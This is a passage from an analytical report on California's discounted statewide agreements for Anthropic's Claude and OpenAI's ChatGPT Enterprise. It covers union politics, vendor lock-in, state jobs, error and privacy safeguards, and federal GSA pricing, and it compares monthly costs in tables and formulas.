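Newsom is widely expected to run for president. In September he visited South Carolina, the first state to vote in the 2028 Democratic primary, and in November he promoted the AI recommendations in Washington. Leaders of the AFL-CIO, the main national federation of unions, and of its California branch began pressing him in February, and said his decisions on nine AI bills would affect whether they backed him for president. Liz Shuler, the AFL-CIO's president, said companies she did not name had spent millions of dollars lobbying against the bills he signed.

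Signing the labour bills could help Newsom with unions and hurt him with technology companies, while announcing cheap AI for state workers could do the reverse.

### Purchasing as a way to regulate

Some people think buying from AI companies makes California a stronger regulator. A company that wants the state's business has to accept its conditions, and may then find it easier to follow them everywhere. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a public affairs firm, told Axios that companies seeking access to California's economy would need to "demonstrate baseline responsible AI practices". Several of Axios' other sources thought the March order might lack strong legal force but would still influence company policies.

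This argument works best for the conditions California already puts in its contracts. Through a contract, the state can control where a supplier processes state data and whether the supplier trains commercial models on it, without passing a law that covers every customer. It can also set contract terms faster than the Legislature can pass a law.

Using state purchasing as leverage works less well for model safety. California had not adopted the new certifications by the time it signed with Anthropic, so it gave up some of its leverage before deciding what to ask for. SB 53 also doesn't make compliance a condition of selling to the state. Legislators could add that condition fairly easily, which would give companies a reason to comply beyond the $1 million maximum penalty.

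California's spending is probably too small to sway Anthropic on much that it cares about. If all 245,912 state employees had half-price seats and each used $20 of Claude a month, the state would pay about $88 million a year. Anthropic risked losing a Pentagon agreement worth up to $100 million a year by refusing to drop two restrictions. Even with a seat for every employee, the discount is also too small a part of the state's budget to make the state much more lenient toward Anthropic. For both sides, publicity and dependence are more plausible sources of influence than money.

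### Lock-in through an introductory discount

Companies often sell a product cheaply at first, because customers who have learned to use it tend to stay when the price rises. Newsom's office did not announce how long Anthropic's discount lasts, so departments cannot rule out that Anthropic is doing the same.

Switching to another assistant can easily cost more than the discount saves. A department with 500 seats saves $60,000 a year at half price. If each employee needed half a day of retraining, switching would cost $90,000 in staff time at the average state wage of about $45 an hour. The department might reasonably pay full price for a year and a half before it switched.

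The main reply is that the agreement is not exclusive. Departments don't have to buy a minimum amount, CDT's catalogue lists other suppliers, and OpenAI now offers a statewide discount too. Workers who use Poppy, the state's own assistant, can already compare several companies' models. Anthropic would therefore risk losing customers if it raised prices sharply.

That reply is convincing for drafting and summarising. Chat tools work in much the same way, and someone who only asks for summaries would probably need less than the estimated half a day to switch. The reply is less convincing for software that departments build around Claude, especially with free help from Anthropic's engineers. A competitor's lower price doesn't help much if a department has to rebuild and retest a system before it can switch. Departments could protect themselves by asking those engineers to build systems that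 work with more than one model, though Anthropic has little reason to suggest it.

### State jobs

When they announced the agreement, Newsom's office and CDT said that AI should help state workers, not replace them. The unions' public statements in September were about the new labour laws, not the Claude agreement. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, welcomed the laws as a way to fight "AI taking over our jobs and workplaces", but said SB 947 "should be a stronger bill". Sandy Reding, president of the California Nurses Association, called the signing "a historic day in California".

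Some public employees gained legal protection earlier in September, when Newsom signed SB 928, which prohibits the California State University from replacing faculty with AI, and AB 2148, which requires public school employees and contractors to be people. The federation's list includes no equivalent for the clerks and analysts in state departments, who are most likely to receive a Claude license. Their protection from replacement depends mostly on union contracts and on the intentions of Newsom, who leaves office in January.

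The promise would also still allow a department to keep all its current staff but leave jobs empty as people retire, relying on Claude to help the remaining employees do more. The state would then employ fewer people without laying anyone off, so SB 951's information about layoffs would not capture the change. Departments do have to meet any duty to notify or bargain with unions before they introduce an AI tool, so unions could ask for limits on vacancies as well as on dismissals.

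SB 947 addresses a different danger, that a manager might use AI to judge employees. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center said in Merchant's *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (2026) that before this year's laws there were "literally no rules of the road" for how employers use electronic monitoring and management by algorithm. If SB 947 covers the state as an employer, a supervisor could still ask Claude to summarise someone's performance record, but could not fire the person based on that summary alone.

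### Errors and privacy

The last objection is that Claude will make mistakes about people's benefits or expose their personal data. California's purchasing process has safeguards against both, including human checks of AI output and limits on what a supplier can do with state data. But departments rate their own risks and keep the forms for low-risk uses instead of sending them to CDT, and cities and counties can skip the assessment. CDT reviews the riskier uses, but it also negotiated and promotes the contract, so it has a stake in the contract's success.

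Stricter regulation of Anthropic would do little about these errors. SB 53 concerns catastrophes, and if a county refused someone food assistance because Claude misread a pay slip, that would fall far below its threshold. The November proposals on shutdowns and self-improving models would not help either. AB 1979 keeps a professional in charge of clinical decisions, but deciding who qualifies for a benefit is not a clinical decision.

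A state department would need a person to verify the output in such a case, but a county only has to follow its own rules and any rules the programme has. The person refused help would probably have to appeal through the programme's ordinary process, and might never learn that AI was involved.

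## The OpenAI agreement of December 2026 and other government discounts

OpenAI announced its own statewide agreement on 4 December 2026, less than three weeks after California's attorney general sued the company. State and local agencies can use ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's assistant for large organisations, with no monthly fee per user and 50% off usage. They don't have to buy a minimum number of seats or commit to any spending, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Strikes Statewide Deal to Give California's Public Servants Access to AI* (2026). To order, an agency asks for a quote and then submits Form 20A, the same form it would use to order Claude.

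The lack of a minimum matters most to small government bodies. A town hall too small to meet Anthropic's standard minimum can give all its staff ChatGPT accounts and pay only for what they use. Large departments also benefit because unused ChatGPT accounts cost nothing, unlike unused Claude seats.

The evidence for some details of the agreement is weak. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Signs Statewide Deal to Bring ChatGPT Enterprise to California's Public Servants*, reports that CDT finalised it on 1 December, that agencies order through SITeS, and that it includes OpenAI's programming interface. Newsroom America's and Constantin's accounts of OpenAI's announcement mention neither a signing date nor the programming interface. Faisal also writes that OpenAI's terms "mirror" Anthropic's, but OpenAI discounted usage, while Anthropic discounted seats.

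The SITeS route is the most likely of these details to be right, since the California Department of Technology requires Form 20A for SITeS orders. If it is right, a state department has to rate the risk of its planned use of ChatGPT, as it would for Claude. Access to the programming interface is plausible because OpenAI includes its models in a similar nationwide offer to governments. That access would help departments that build their own tools and don't benefit from a discount on seats. Faisal reports that agencies get access but doesn't say that it is half price.

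### Claude's head start and the other suppliers

Claude was the first AI productivity tool on SITeS, and ChatGPT followed about five months later. Claude was never exclusive. In July 2025 the California Department of Technology was already telling departments how to buy ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot by other routes. When Newsom announced the Claude agreement, the California Governor's Office (2026) described SITeS as a portal that "centralizes AI tools in one place", which implies more than one product.

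The other suppliers on SITeS are harder to identify. By early November, the California Department of Technology (CDT) had six suppliers of general productivity tools in its online catalogue, with six products in total, but the catalogue's front page does not name them. The catalogue covers "various CDT statewide contracts", so some of the six may sell through older agreements, such as the state's cloud contracts, rather than SITeS. Anthropic is almost certainly one of the six. Microsoft and Google are obvious candidates, but that is a guess. CDT also named no suppliers when it opened the SITeS contracts in June. The contracts on Cal eProcure would show which suppliers are on SITeS.

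The head start probably did little to tie departments to Claude, except those that had already built software around it. A department that bought a year of seats in July paid about $120 for each at half price, so it would lose little money by switching. It can also keep both, because ChatGPT accounts have no fixed cost.

### What a light and a heavy user would pay

One way to compare the two discounts is to work out the monthly bills for an office worker and a programmer, assuming that a Claude seat lists at $20 a month and that California's discount halves only that fee. ChatGPT Enterprise normally costs $15 per user a month before usage, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). In this example, the office worker's monthly usage of either product comes to $20 at list price, and the programmer's comes to $200.

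| Monthly bill | Claude, full price | Claude, California price | ChatGPT, full price | ChatGPT, California price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker | $40 | $30 | $35 | $10 |
| Programmer | $220 | $210 | $215 | $100 |

Anthropic's discount takes $10 off each bill. OpenAI's takes $25 off the office worker's bill and $115 off the programmer's. On these assumptions, ChatGPT is cheaper for both, and the gap is much wider for the programmer.

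The weakest assumption is that the same work costs the same on both products. The companies set their own prices per token, and one model may need many more tokens than another to finish a task. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) cites a complaint from the research firm Gartner that AI suppliers are not open about how they calculate and bill tokens. A department therefore can't work out from price lists what the same work would cost on each product.

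It can work out how big the difference would have to be. Let U be the list price of a person's monthly usage on Claude, and suppose the same work costs k times as much at ChatGPT's list prices. The two California bills are equal when:

0.5kU = 10 + U, or k = 2 + 20/U

k is 3 for the office worker and 2.1 for the programmer. ChatGPT would have to cost more than twice as much for the same work before Claude became cheaper. That could happen with some models and tasks, so a department should try a sample of its own work on both before it orders many accounts.

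Price also matters less than quality to heavy users. In a four-week pilot in Utah, 34 state developers used Claude Code, and 71% reported saving at least 20 hours, according to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026). The developers estimated their own savings and Anthropic chose to publish them, so the true figure may be lower. But 20 hours of an average California state employee's time costs about $900, and the programmer's two bills differ by only $110. Claude would be worth the extra money if it saved a programmer three more hours a month than ChatGPT did.

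The bill is hard to predict under either discount. A supplier of ChatGPT Enterprise estimated, in a document hosted by WBUR (2026), that a typical policy analyst consumes 3,500 to 5,000 units of usage a year, depending on how much long or analytical work they do. The high estimate is over 40% above the low one, even for one kind of office job. Like Anthropic, the supplier offered to cap usage, and a department new to AI would be wise to accept.

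### From $1 offers to discounts on usage

OpenAI gave California the same terms it had offered every American government since September. Those terms developed from a much cheaper federal offer.

In August 2025 OpenAI and GSA, the federal purchasing agency, offered ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). Agencies had previously paid $191 per user a year, a GSA spokesperson said in Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. Anthropic matched the price the same month, and GSA offered Claude for up to a year with technical support included.

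Anthropic's offer originally ran until 10 August 2026, according to *OneGov Initiative*, a page by the government software reseller Carahsoft. By September the end date was 30 September, and Anthropic then extended it to 31 October, according to Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*. Will, Wilkinson and Robles (2026), in *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month*, all give the price as $1 per user. Either the terms had changed since GSA's announcement or the reporters were repeating a mistake. The difference matters little in practice, since an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $1,000 instead of $1.

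OpenAI replaced its $1 offer first. The new offer, which it calls OneGov 2.0, was announced on 10 September. It dropped the $15 monthly fee and halved the price of usage for 27 months from 1 October. State, local and tribal governments could use the offer for the first time. GSA said they could order directly, through resellers or through some cloud marketplaces.

In principle, California's agencies could therefore get ChatGPT at this price two months before the state's agreement. The December agreement mainly gives them a California contract and a familiar way to order, so departments don't have to fit a federal offer into the state's own purchasing rules. That is useful, but the 50% discount is poor evidence that California bargained well with OpenAI.

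Anthropic followed on 27 October with a 40% discount for governments at every level, again with no minimum. The discount covers Claude Enterprise, the API, and Claude for Government, a version with stricter federal security approval. Agencies that buy Claude through cloud companies will get it in the coming months. Anthropic cited an estimate that the agreement will save the government $1 billion. At 40% off, governments would have to buy $2.5 billion of Claude at list price to save that much.

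| Offer | Price | Who can buy | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, August 2025 | $1 per agency | Federal agencies | Ended 30 September 2026 |
| Claude, August 2025 | $1 per agency, later reported as $1 per user | Federal agencies | Extended to 31 October 2026 |
| Claude, June 2026 | 50% off seats | California state and local agencies | Not announced |
| ChatGPT, September 2026 | No monthly fee, 50% off usage | Governments at all levels | 31 December 2028 |
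| Claude, October 2026 | 40% off usage | Governments at all levels | January 2029 |
| ChatGPT, December 2026 | No monthly fee, 50% off usage | California state and local agencies | Not announced |

Google, Perplexity and xAI still sell their assistants to the federal government for less than 50 cents per agency, according to GSA's price list of 25 November. Those offers end in February or March 2027, and state and local governments can't use them.

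The federal offers are an example of the lock-in that critics fear from California's discount. Wilkinson reports that agencies were struggling with their dependence on promotional prices as the $1 deals neared their end. A federal office that paid $1 for Claude in October now pays 60% of the list price for every token, a steep increase that competition between the two companies may have limited.

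California could face something similar at the end of 2028. If OpenAI's price for the state expires along with the nationwide offer, the office worker's monthly bill would rise from $10 to $35 and the programmer's from $100 to $215.

### How the federal discount fits with the federal label

GSA agreed to the 40% discount about a month after an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The two decisions are legally compatible because the designation covers only certain Pentagon purchases and GSA's agreement serves mostly civilian agencies. Wilkinson wrote that Anthropic's relationship with officials outside the Pentagon "appears to be solid". According to Anthropic, use of Claude in federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year.

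The agreement still needs a political explanation, because Judge Lin's rulings had left civilian agencies free to use Claude but did not require GSA to negotiate a discount that lasts until 2029. GSA chose to do so eight months after suspending Anthropic's models on its own AI service. California's agreement is harder to see as defiance of Washington when, by the end of October, part of the Trump administration was itself offering discounted Claude to California's cities.

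The price list could mislead a Pentagon buyer. GSA lists the Claude offer as open to "all federal" agencies and does not mention a Pentagon exception. Some Claude models on Amazon's cloud also have security approval for sensitive but unclassified Pentagon work. That approval means the system is secure enough to hold the data, but it does not remove the label.

### Whether California's half price is still unusual

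By December, every government in the country could get 50% off ChatGPT usage, so half price was no longer unusual. California's agencies can also use the 40% offer, which in many cases gives them a better price for Claude than the state's own discount.

It is unclear whether the 40% applies to seats. Anthropic describes a discount on Claude Enterprise as a whole, but GSA lists only tokens. Suppose that seats stay at the full $20. The office worker would then cost $32 a month under the nationwide offer and $30 under California's, while the programmer would cost $140 instead of $210. The two offers cost the same when:

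20 + 0.6U = 10 + U, or U = $25

Claude costs less under the nationwide offer for anyone who uses more than $25 of it a month. If the 40% discount also applies to seats, that threshold falls to $5.

A department with 450 of these office workers and 50 programmers would pay $288,000 a year for Claude at California's price and $256,800 at the nationwide price. ChatGPT would cost $114,000 if the same work cost the same on both products.

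California may have a better deal than this comparison suggests. Its contract could include a usage discount that officials did not announce, or Anthropic could let the state combine the two offers. Combining half-price seats with 40% off usage would bring the monthly cost to $22 for the office worker and $130 for the programmer. Anthropic did not mention California in October or say whether buyers can combine discounts, so CDT has good reason to ask. Until CDT gets an answer, a department should request quotes under both offers.

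The free help is also less unusual than it was in June. Anthropic is starting a programme to help agencies adopt Claude under the nationwide offer, and OpenAI promises governments training, setup help and advice on controlling costs.

California's agreement still gives departments a contract that CDT has already negotiated and an ordering process built for state rules. It would cost about $2,400 a year less than the nationwide offer for 100 office workers, if seats under that offer are full price, but $42,000 a year more for 50 programmers.
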